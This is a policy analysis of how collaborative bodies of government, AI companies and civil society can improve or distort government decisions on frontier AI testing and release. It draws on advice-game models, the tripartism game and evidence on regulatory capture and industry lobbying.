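# Government, company and civil society collaboration on AI safety: when it improves government decisions

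## The bodies, the three parties and what counts as a better decision

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have to decide whether the law should require outsiders to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before the public can use it. They also have to decide on standards, meaning what the tests must cover and what result is good enough. Sometimes a government has to decide whether to let a company release a particular model, delay the release or limit it to certain users.

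Companies hold much of the knowledge these decisions require. Governments have therefore set up joint bodies with them, or been offered such bodies, and some of these include civil society. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as consumer, rights, labour and safety organisations; academics count separately. A collaborative body is any standing or temporary body in which government, companies and civil society work together on policy.

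*Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, attributes the difficulty of engaging the private sector to the fact that governments have the authority to make rules while firms have the capability the rules cover. Industry developed nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. The brief also objects to treating "the private sector" as a single party. This matters when choosing members for a collaborative body, because a frontier developer and a hospital chain that buys its software want different things. The brief leaves institutional design to a later paper.

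### Why governments look for help

RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published a longer version of the argument in June 2026. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape economies and societies) in time. They give three reasons: private firms do most of the frontier research and deployment, the technology moves faster than policy and regulation cycles, and most of the places AI will affect are outside direct state control.

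The report proposes tasks for business and civil society. Developers, cloud providers and high-risk users of AI would run dedicated risk teams and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Large purchasers, investors and insurers would make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions and community organisations would plan for job losses and give the public credible information. Most of this could happen without any joint body, so the report supports collaborative bodies only indirectly.

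Its evidence comes from a targeted literature review, interviews with practitioners and observations from five tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. In RAND's Day After AGI series, for instance, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and recommend a government response. Girven describes these sessions as lasting two hours. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

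Methods like these are good at showing whom officials would try to call, what information they would lack, and which steps practitioners consider feasible. They can't show what a real company would hand over when a release worth billions was at stake, and five exercises are far too few to compare decisions made with outside help to decisions made without it. RAND's subtitle calls the results "early findings", which seems right. Even if more exercises showed that governments can't manage alone, they wouldn't show that collaboration is the best response, because governments might do better by hiring their own engineers or forcing companies to disclose what they know.

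### What each party brings

Companies have the models, the staff who built them and the data on how people use them. In a joint business statement, AfICTA, an African alliance of technology businesses, gives a typical list of what companies can contribute: expertise, infrastructure, technical capabilities, investment and implementation experience. It also asks governments to put partnership with business at the centre of efforts to speed up AI adoption. A government deciding whether to slow a release needs the same expertise for a different purpose.

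Government has the legal authority and public mandate to require a test or forbid a release, but it is often short of technical knowledge. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, observe that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI and often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate it.

Civil society organisations know about harms because the people who suffer them are often their members or clients, and they don't depend on selling the product. Some evidence suggests that they also do more research than businesses before advising government. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources from 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited about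 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and roughly eight times as many research articles.

The number of citations is a poor measure of their quality, and a company's most useful evidence, its internal test results, may never be cited. Organisations that don't depend on sales can also have interests of their own. Of the 38 commenters that most often cited their own organisation's work, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

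The larger problem for civil society is that it is outnumbered. Aaronson and Moreno counted who answered three government consultations on AI. Nonprofits and charities sent 65 of the 447 published submissions in Australia and 17 of 326 in the United States. In Colombia, civil society organisations sent 3 of 73.

### Five kinds of body

Collaborative bodies differ mostly in what they produce for the government. Not all of them include all three parties; testing partnerships in particular often leave out civil society.

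- An advisory board gives recommendations, which officials are free to ignore. The Fernald Citizens Task Force advised the US Department of Energy on cleaning up a nuclear weapons plant in Ohio. The department credited it with a plan that saved taxpayers more than $2 billion, as Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, recounts.
- A standards consortium works out shared technical methods, such as how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one for AI safety in 2024.
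- In a rule-drafting process, outside parties help to write the text of a rule or code and public authorities decide whether to accept it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came about this way in July 2025, and the European Commission and the AI Board then assessed it as adequate, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) records.
- A testing partnership gives a public institute access to a company's models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. Examination by outsiders before the public can use a model is called pre-release testing.
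- A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for that industry, sometimes under a government agency. US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and it sets performance standards for their plants and sends teams to inspect them. Something similar may come to AI with the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI; Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* quotes the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calling for a "U.S.-led standards body".

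None of these is known to work best. The nearest large body of evidence comes from environmental policy. The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) reviewed several decades of American experience, compared formats for involving the public, and found none that worked best in general. Each format had produced good decisions in some cases and failed in others.

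### Capture and industry dominance

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly turns policy away from the public interest and towards its own interests. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, who call a shift in policy capture only if the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. A rule that suits an industry may instead be a coincidence, an official's mistake, or a good rule that companies also like.

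Industry dominance means that companies supply most of a body's members, money, information or drafting. A membership list and a set of accounts are often enough to establish it. Dominance makes capture easier, but either can occur without the other. Company engineers might write nearly all of a testing standard and still make it strict, and a firm with only one seat might repeatedly sway decisions to its advantage.

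People easily confuse the two, as the use of an 1892 letter shows. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' new regulator. Olney expected the commission, as it aged, to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

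Some writers define capture more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats it as a tendency of regulation to drift over time towards the preferences of concentrated industry groups, and lists three conditions that strengthen it, all present in AI: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. This definition includes slow drift that nobody planned, but it also makes ordinary persuasion look like capture, which is a serious problem when judging a body whose whole purpose is to let companies persuade officials. The stricter definition is more useful here, even though it requires proof of intent and will miss some real cases.

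Carpenter and Moss also classify capture by how much harm it does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, the regulation still does some net good, though less than it should. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If so, finding weak capture in a collaborative body is a reason to try repairing the body before considering whether to close it.

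### What makes a decision better

The counterfactual decision is the decision the government would have made without the collaborative body. The body improves a decision if the actual decision is closer than the counterfactual one to what a well-informed government acting for the public would choose.

Suppose a government plans to require tests only for cyberattack skills, and an advisory board persuades it to add tests for help with biological weapons. If a well-informed government would want both, the board has improved the decision. If officials would have added the second test anyway, the board deserves no credit. If company members talk the government out of a useful test, the decision is worse, even if everyone involved is pleased with it.

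Both halves of the definition are hard to observe. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and nobody sees what the government would have decided without the outside parties. Beierle, who studied public involvement in US environmental decisions, thought the ideal method was to compare matched decisions made with and without outside parties, but that researchers could rarely do this for more than a handful of cases. Beierle's team instead screened more than 1,800 case studies, kept 239 and coded each for what the participants contributed and whether the result was better than the likely alternative. Of the 172 cases with enough information for an overall outcome score, 117 scored high.

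An observer of an AI body can look for similar traces:

1. New information reached the decision-maker.
2. The decision-maker considered more options.
3. The decision changed.
4. The result held up later.

Among Beierle's cases that could be scored on each measure, participants added information in 49 of 58 and came up with innovative ideas in 29 of 35. But those totals leave out every case whose author didn't mention the subject, and authors may well report a contribution more readily than its absence. The coding also assumed that some input is better than none. That assumption is reasonable when residents describe their own river, but much less safe when a company describes its own product, because a selective account can leave officials worse informed than no account at all.

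Changes in decisions are harder to find, and an official's acknowledgement of advice is poor evidence of one. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the instances where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will survive in court. Aaronson and Moreno likewise found little sign that officials in the three countries they studied had acted on what they heard. Even when a decision changes, it may not improve, because a body captured by industry can change decisions too.

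There is little evidence on whether results hold up, even in environmental policy. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, describes Langbein's comparison of eight rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with affected parties and six that it wrote in the usual way. Participants rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the science and the chance of surviving a legal challenge, but those rules ended up in court just as often as the others.

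### Better decisions and legitimacy

Legitimacy is the extent to which the people affected by a decision accept it. It has value of its own, since people cooperate more readily with decisions they accept. Advocates of broad membership often appeal to legitimacy. Participants quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, warned that without broad participation, AI governance risks being rejected as illegitimate.

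A body can give a decision legitimacy without improving it. In an experiment by Arvai, which the National Academies chapter describes, 378 people read about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. The decision and the facts about its risks and benefits were the same for everyone, but some read that experts had planned the mission, and others read that public participation had counted equally with expert knowledge. The second group supported the decision significantly more, though both groups ranked the risks about the same. AI summits may have had a similar effect. According to *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, governments have gradually opened these meetings to civil society and researchers, but those groups' power to shape the outcomes has stayed limited.

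Conversely, some scientific assessments of global environmental problems kept non-scientists out to protect their credibility, and lost legitimacy and relevance with the people who were supposed to use them.

More often, quality and legitimacy rise together. Across the 239 environmental cases, ratings for decision quality, trust, conflict resolution and two other goals were all positively correlated with one another, with a median correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect). The National Academies panel concluded that improving quality or legitimacy does not require sacrificing the other, but warned that legitimacy does not guarantee quality.

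Some of the apparent agreement in this research may come from how researchers measure success. Much of the research relies on participants' own ratings, and people who enjoyed a process tend to rate everything about it highly. In a set of studies of American estuaries, people involved in 20 estuaries with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and fairness, and more effective policies, than people in 10 without one, but the 20 did worse on a measure of how far they actually cooperated. They may have started with harder problems, or the progress may have been symbolic; the panel could not tell which. An AI body that surveys its own members to find out whether it works will have the same problem.

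## Deciding whether advice from interested parties will help

A collaborative body can improve a decision only if officials learn something from it, and the people who could teach them the most about frontier AI are employed by companies that want a particular answer. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using simple mathematical models in which an adviser knows the facts and an official makes the decision. The models leave out most of what happens in a real committee, but they show the conditions under which a biased adviser's advice is useful. A government can check for those conditions before it sets up a collaborative body.

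### One adviser with a stake in the answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice from an interested party. In an AI version, suppose a government has to decide how freely a company may release a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (keep it in the laboratory) to 1 (give it to everyone at once). The company knows which point on the scale is right, while officials consider every point equally likely. The company wants a decision more permissive than the right one by a fixed amount b, its bias, and officials know b. The company can tell them anything without penalty, which is why economists call this kind of advice cheap talk.

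The loss from a mistake is the square of the distance between the decision and the right answer, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. Officials who get no advice do best to choose 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Asking the company for the exact answer doesn't work. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, gives an example in which the right answer is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the company has a bias of 3/16, meaning it wants a decision that much higher than the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 0. If the company tells the truth and officials believe it, the decision is 3/16 away from what the company wants. If it reports 1/4 and they believe it, the decision is only 1/16 away. So the company exaggerates, and officials who expect this stop believing exact figures.

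A vague report can still be believable. The company reports only a range, and the ranges are wide enough that reporting the next one up would lead to a decision too permissive even for the company. With a bias of 0.05, there are three such ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Officials then choose the middle of the reported range (0.07, 0.30 or 0.73). If the right answer is 0.10, the company wants 0.15, which is closer to 0.07 than to 0.30, so it truthfully reports the lowest range.

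Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, as *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives, and N ranges are possible only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). Within a range of length l the expected squared error is l²/12, a step that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses in a test of whether language models give honest advice. Averaging over all the ranges gives

expected squared error = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

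where N is the largest number of ranges that the bias allows.

| Bias b | Ranges the company can credibly report | Expected squared error with advice | Squared error if the company decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Advice keeps most of its value when the company's bias is small. At a bias of 0.05, it removes about four-fifths of officials' expected error. At 0.2, it removes about a quarter, because the company can credibly tell officials only whether the right answer is below 0.1. At 0.25 or above, the advice conveys no information.

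The ranges are also narrowest at the end of the scale the company likes least, so a company's warning about its own model is much more precise than its assurance that a model is safe. Officials should therefore give the warning more weight.

These figures are a best case, because even when useful advice is possible, the model always has another stable outcome in which the adviser's statements carry no information and officials ignore them. Crawford and Sobel found that officials do better as the two sides' aims get closer, but this result assumes that both sides settle on the most informative outcome.

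The last column of the table supports self-regulation only if officials know the company's bias. A company that made the decision itself would use everything it knows and miss by exactly b, which at biases of 0.05 and 0.2 is better than advising officials who only partly believe it. But if the bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, letting the company decide gives an expected squared error of 0.126, which is worse than having no adviser. Few governments could say how far a company's wishes depart from the public interest, and the gap probably grows when a rival is about to release something better.

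A company that wants approval regardless of the facts can still give useful advice if officials ask it to compare options instead of rating each one. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale, so its praise for either good is uninformative. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. When the buyer learns this, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both buyer and seller are better off. Similarly, a developer that opposes all mandatory testing might honestly tell officials which of two dangers most needs a test, as long as the tests would cost it about the same. Wolitzky doubts how robust this result is, since even a slight preference between the options could determine the adviser's answer.

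### Adding a second adviser

Governments that worry about a biased adviser often add more advisers. Whether this helps depends on which way the new ones are biased. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the model to two experts who both know the right answer and speak in turn. It finds that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, a longer debate that allows rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

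Intuitively, a second adviser who wants the same outcome as the first gains from the first one's exaggeration and has no reason to correct it, whereas an opponent does. If five developers on a frontier AI advisory body all want lighter testing, the government may learn no more from them than from one.

The order in which advisers speak matters, though. Wolitzky describes a way to get two advisers with different biases to tell the truth, as long as those biases are small compared with the range of possible decisions. Officials ask both at the same time and, if the answers differ, take an extreme decision that both advisers would hate. A real government could hardly ban a model because two companies had disagreed about it, but asking companies separately is easy and makes it harder for them to agree on a story.

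The advantage of opposed experts may also disappear when a government delegates the decision to them. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help even if their bias is the same as the first expert's or larger, and the government prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. Krishna and Morgan's result is therefore useful for choosing advisers but a poor guide to designing a self-regulatory organisation.

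*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides models of advice into those where officials can't check advisers' claims and those where advisers can withhold facts but not lie about them. For an example of the second kind, suppose officials know that a company has run a safety test and that it would publish a good result. If it says nothing, they infer that the result was not good. A company with a middling result then has a reason to publish, so that officials don't mistake it for a bad one, and the same reasoning applies to each lower result, down to the worst.

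Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when officials can depend on advice from people with a stake in the decision. A single biased adviser is enough if officials know what it wants and what facts it could have, because they can then assume that anything it leaves out would hurt its case. Officials who don't know this, for instance because they have no idea which tests a company ran, can be misled by what the adviser leaves out. Adding more advisers doesn't generally solve this problem, but adding one with sufficiently opposed interests can, because a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other, which will report it.

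The government also needs someone to find the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered investigators whose reward depends on the final decision. If one investigator finds evidence for both sides, the findings cancel out and the government leaves things as they are, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. The investigator therefore earns the same reward as for doing no work. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, have better reasons to search. Courts work roughly like this, and so do the US states that employ consumer advocates to argue against electricity companies' requests for higher prices.

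These arguments for an opponent hold only if the opposing adviser knows the facts or can check them. Suppose a company reports that its model gives no useful help in making biological weapons, and a safety organisation that has never seen the model objects. Officials learn nothing from the objection, because the organisation would have objected whether the report was true or false. If the organisation could rerun the tests, officials would learn something whether or not it objected. Without access to models or results, civil society members may still know about harms in the outside world, but they can't correct what companies report about their systems.

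### The tripartism game

An advice model covers a single decision, but regulators and companies deal with each other for years. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) studies how their relationship develops. It starts from John Scholz's game about a factory that emits sulphur. The agency can be flexible, overlooking technical violations, or strict, enforcing every rule. The firm can cooperate with the aim of the law or evade it. Each pair of choices determines how much sulphur is removed in a year and the cost to the firm.

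| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Regardless of what the other does, the agency gains 25 tons by being strict and the firm saves $1 million by evading. If each follows its own interest in a single round, the agency is strict, the firm evades, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. The agency gets 75 tons instead of 100, and the firm spends $3 million instead of $2 million.

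Two sides that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. With Scholz's figures, this works if each side values the next round at more than half the present one, after allowing for the chance that there won't be a next round.

Cooperation and regulatory capture both depend on lasting relationships between officials and companies. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. This could reflect either cooperation or capture. Few companies develop frontier AI and few people understand the systems, so a joint body is likely to have most of these features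 from the start. The usual precaution against corruption is to rotate which firms officials deal with, but this also breaks up the relationships that make cooperation worthwhile.

Ayres and Braithwaite model regulatory capture as officials' sympathy for the firm. Through lobbying, friendship or bribes, officials come to give the firm's costs some weight, from 0 (none) to 1 (they care about nothing else). Suppose punishing a firm that evades a rule costs the firm $2 million and avoids 25 tons of sulphur, which the public values at $1 million. Officials who give the firm's costs a weight above one-third will let the evasion pass.

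The same sympathy can do good. Being strict with a firm that is already cooperating also gains the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million, so officials who give the firm's interests a weight above one-third will stop being strict. If the officials and the firm had been stuck in hostility, this could move them to cooperation, which removes more sulphur at a lower cost. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. By Carpenter and Moss's definition it is not capture, because policy has moved towards the public interest.

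With these figures, officials who are sympathetic enough to treat honest firms reasonably are also sympathetic enough to overlook cheating. The two thresholds can differ with other figures, but a firm that has won enough sympathy to pass both will always choose to cheat. Preventing this requires a way to punish evasion without making officials harsh towards firms that cooperate.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which adds a public interest group with three rights. The group gets all the information the regulator has, so it can tell whether a firm is cooperating or evading. It has a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, so it can object before they settle. It can also sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator, so the regulator and the firm have to take its objections seriously.

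Capture costs more when other groups can prosecute as well as the agency. In Scholz's game, a firm that has been cooperating saves $1 million a year by switching to evasion if the agency looks away. If winning over the agency costs $400,000, the firm profits from doing so. If two other groups can also prosecute, and each costs as much to win over, the total is $1.2 million and the firm does better to obey. If even one group refuses, the firm wastes what it spent on the others, and Ayres and Braithwaite think some activists are immune to lobbying at any price.

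Information matters as much as the power to sue. A group that can't tell whether a firm is cooperating always attacks, because it gains 25 tons by attacking whether or not the firm cooperates. A group that can tell has a reason to leave cooperating firms alone so that they keep cooperating. On this account, campaign groups are hostile partly because they are excluded, so officials who exclude them for being hostile add to the hostility.

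A firm may also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's seat open to challenge rather than adding a supervisor, who would need supervising in turn. Rival groups could compete for the seat, and members could replace a representative who had betrayed their interests. This works only if members can see what their representative agreed to and at least some of them read the minutes.

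Braithwaite had seen a version of this while heading the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations in the early 1980s. *Tripartism* (1991), an article version of the argument, describes how the federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 technical standards committees at a time. It declined seats on others "for the time being" but asked for their drafts and minutes. The national standards association tended to warn the federation when consumer interests were at stake, because the federation would probably find out anyway and make trouble.

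Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism purely theoretical. They also designed the game for enforcing existing laws, and say that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. Most bodies proposed for frontier AI advise on rules or help to write them, so the game supports these less directly than it supports a body that monitors testing or compliance. A seat on an advisory board, with no right to the regulator's information and no enforcement power, gives a group much less than tripartism does.

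### Objections to relying on public interest groups

Public interest groups have their own interests. They need members, donations and attention, and some of their leaders want political careers. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. It concludes that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

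Part of the reply is that the theory doesn't depend on selfless groups. Ayres and Braithwaite say that the third party will usually be a private interest: a trade union for workplace safety, car rental firms for the quality of cars, flour millers for the price of wheat. The advice models support this, since a second adviser is useful in them because it has an opposing aim and knows the facts. In AI, an insurer or a hospital chain that would bear the cost of a faulty system might check a developer better than a charity with no engineers.

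This reply fails when the third party wants the same thing as the firm. In Australia, car workers' unions and manufacturers together secured high tariffs at the expense of car buyers, and Ayres and Braithwaite didn't expect one consumer representative on the industry's authority to change that. Similarly, a civil society seat on an AI body adds little if its holder agrees with the companies on the question being decided.

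Ayres and Braithwaite think an overzealous group is unlikely to push the outcome too far the other way. If the regulator bargains for the level the law requires and the firm for less, a group that asks for more will normally bring the result closer to the law. They calculate that the group would make the result worse only if it were equally powerful and started more than twice as far above the legal level as the firm started below it. This assumes the law sets roughly the right level, which is hard to assume for frontier AI, where governments are still deciding what to require.

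Evidence from American workplaces is mixed. Scholz compared safety enforcement in 34 states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may cause complaints. Rees studied a programme in which joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection. The committees solved most problems by agreement, without consulting the rules. In the few serious disputes, managers insisted on doing only what the rules required, and sometimes imposed their reading of the rules without giving reasons. Workers' representatives often deferred. In these cases the third party was too weak to be a threat. Civil society groups facing large AI companies also seem more likely to be too weak than too powerful.

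Seidenfeld raises a broader objection in *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*, which examines three American attempts to share regulation with outside parties: negotiated rules, citizen lawsuits against rule-breakers, and Project XL, an Environmental Protection Agency programme. None met Seidenfeld's standard for true collaboration, in which members seek real consensus instead of strategic advantage and every significantly affected interest has a representative. Stable collaboration requires at least a local issue, a community of groups willing to cooperate, and the power to exclude fringe groups that might want to wreck the process.

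National rules for frontier AI fail the first of these conditions and perhaps the others. But Seidenfeld is criticizing a system in which government steps back and helps the parties reach an agreement. A government that keeps the decision for itself doesn't need them to agree. It needs an informed critic to point out where a company's account is wrong, and a critic can do that even if the dispute is never resolved. Seidenfeld also supports experiments one facility at a time, which in AI might mean jointly reviewing one model's tests before setting up a joint body for the whole industry.

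The two positions conflict on excluding fringe groups. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on outsiders who could take over the seat, while Seidenfeld wants the mainstream to be able to exclude some of them. Critics of the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules called them a "closed shop". A body could reduce the conflict by limiting its seats but publishing its papers, so excluded groups can at least see what they would have contested.

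### When an alternative is better

Before creating an advisory body, officials can write down what they would decide without one and which facts would change their minds. If they can't list any such facts, ordinary consultation is the better start. The government publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and the process ends there. This suits questions on which many people each know a little, and it gives companies less of the repeated contact that encourages capture. It works badly when a dispute depends on facts that only the companies have, because nobody questions what they write. Krishna and Morgan's result on rebuttal suggests that governments could easily improve consultation by publishing the comments and giving everyone a few weeks to answer them.

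If officials can specify the information they need and a company has it on record, they should usually require the company to disclose it. A law that makes developers hand over their safety test results, with penalties for false statements, is better than relying on someone to volunteer them at a meeting. Such a law is most useful when officials can't tell which tests a company has run, because they then can't infer much from its silence. But the law covers only the kinds of records that lawmakers thought to name. It can also discourage companies from running tests that might embarrass them, unless it requires those tests too.

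A government needs someone to read the advice it receives, and in-house staff are the best choice for questions that recur often or on which every available outside adviser has a large bias. Staff who share the government's aims have almost no bias, so a little expertise inside government can be more useful than a lot outside it.

In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modelled a decision-maker who has an imperfect, unbiased signal about the right answer, and found that having this signal can make an adviser's report less informative. A government that hires a few experts may therefore get less informative advice from companies. This finding applies when officials have their own rough idea of the answer. Staff who can test a company's specific claims are in the situation Milgrom and Roberts described, where even a biased adviser may have to reveal what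 it knows.

A collaborative body is the better choice when the knowledge officials need is mostly in people's heads, so no law could order a company to hand it over, and when the question keeps changing. Designing tests for dangerous capabilities is a good candidate. Engineers know which tests a model can pass without being safe, and the answer may change with each new model. Outside researchers can rerun a proposed test and object if it is too easy. By contrast, if officials want to know how many security breaches a company had last year, they can require it to report the number.

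The case for an advisory body is weakest when companies' goals differ greatly from the public's needs and no one else can check the companies' claims. In that situation, adding more companies won't help. The government should first hire staff and require companies to disclose information. It should create the body once those staff, or an outside group with access to the evidence, can tell when a company is wrong.

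## How companies come to dominate AI policy

The advice models above start when a company makes a claim and officials decide how far to believe it. Companies can also influence a decision much earlier, by shaping the question officials ask, paying for the research they read or helping to elect the politicians who appoint them. Balancing the membership of a collaborative body blocks only some of these routes, so its designers need to know about the others.

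In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) were the first to map the ways industry influences AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

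| Route | Interviews that named it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, host events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing |
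| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and what they publish |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a route, which may differ from how much it changes policy. Showing people a list also prompts them to agree with it, and many of the interviewees work for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention. Most interviewees still thought that industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

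### Setting the agenda

Companies set the agenda partly by arguing, for example, that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. They also publish their own safety policies, which officials may then treat as the norm, and propose ways of measuring harm. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI. The researcher thought this focus on text and images also left police and military uses unexamined.

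Technical detail can narrow a discussion too. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about engineering to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows them better and can always produce more. A body that designs tests is particularly at risk because it has to discuss engineering. Its members may spend a year on how to run a test without asking whether the law should require it.

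In Europe, the agenda moved from applying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to loosening it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 2025, before the act was fully in effect, the European Commission had adopted industry's call to "simplify" it.

A company can go further and draft a law itself. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic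 replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

Whoever writes the first draft of a bill chooses the starting point, though Congress is free to ignore the draft. Interest groups of every kind write such drafts. If a draft has no licensing, critics have to argue for adding it, and they can't begin until they have seen the text. In this case the draft leaked, and Anthropic promised a change after critics saw it. A collaborative body can reduce the drafter's advantage by having government staff write the first draft, or by showing a company's draft to every member at the same time.

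### Private access

Advocacy covers lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings. In 2023, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations add to large companies' influence, because officials may mistake a position decided by a few large members for the consensus of an industry.

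Techdirt, a technology news site, quotes a 2026 Axios report that the White House had invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear an overview of its new framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework, which the White House did not plan to publish, would let developers choose to submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release.

The government has to tell companies how to submit a model, and some details of security tests should stay secret. But nobody else can criticise a framework that only the companies and the government have seen. If a collaborative body works on such a framework, its civil society members need at least the same briefing as the companies. Otherwise they will be commenting on a document they know only from news reports.

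### Research and information

Companies can influence academic research without asking researchers to change their conclusions. University laboratories often can't afford the computing power needed to work on large models, so they depend on companies for it and tend to study what is useful to those companies. Companies can also give grants, professorships or advisory board seats to researchers who already agree with them. An academic who joins a collaborative body as a neutral expert may be sincere and still hold the seat because of a career that a company helped to build.

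Birhane and colleagues list further methods from a 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues on industry influence in technology research: companies publish their internal research selectively, design studies in ways that favour a result, and make independent research harder. The last matters most to officials trying to check a company's claims, because it leaves fewer researchers who could contradict the company.

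Information management means disclosing information selectively, a risk identified in the advice models. Interviewees gave the example of OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 in 2023 than it had about its earlier AI models. Companies also pick out good uses of AI to show officials, which makes new rules seem less necessary.

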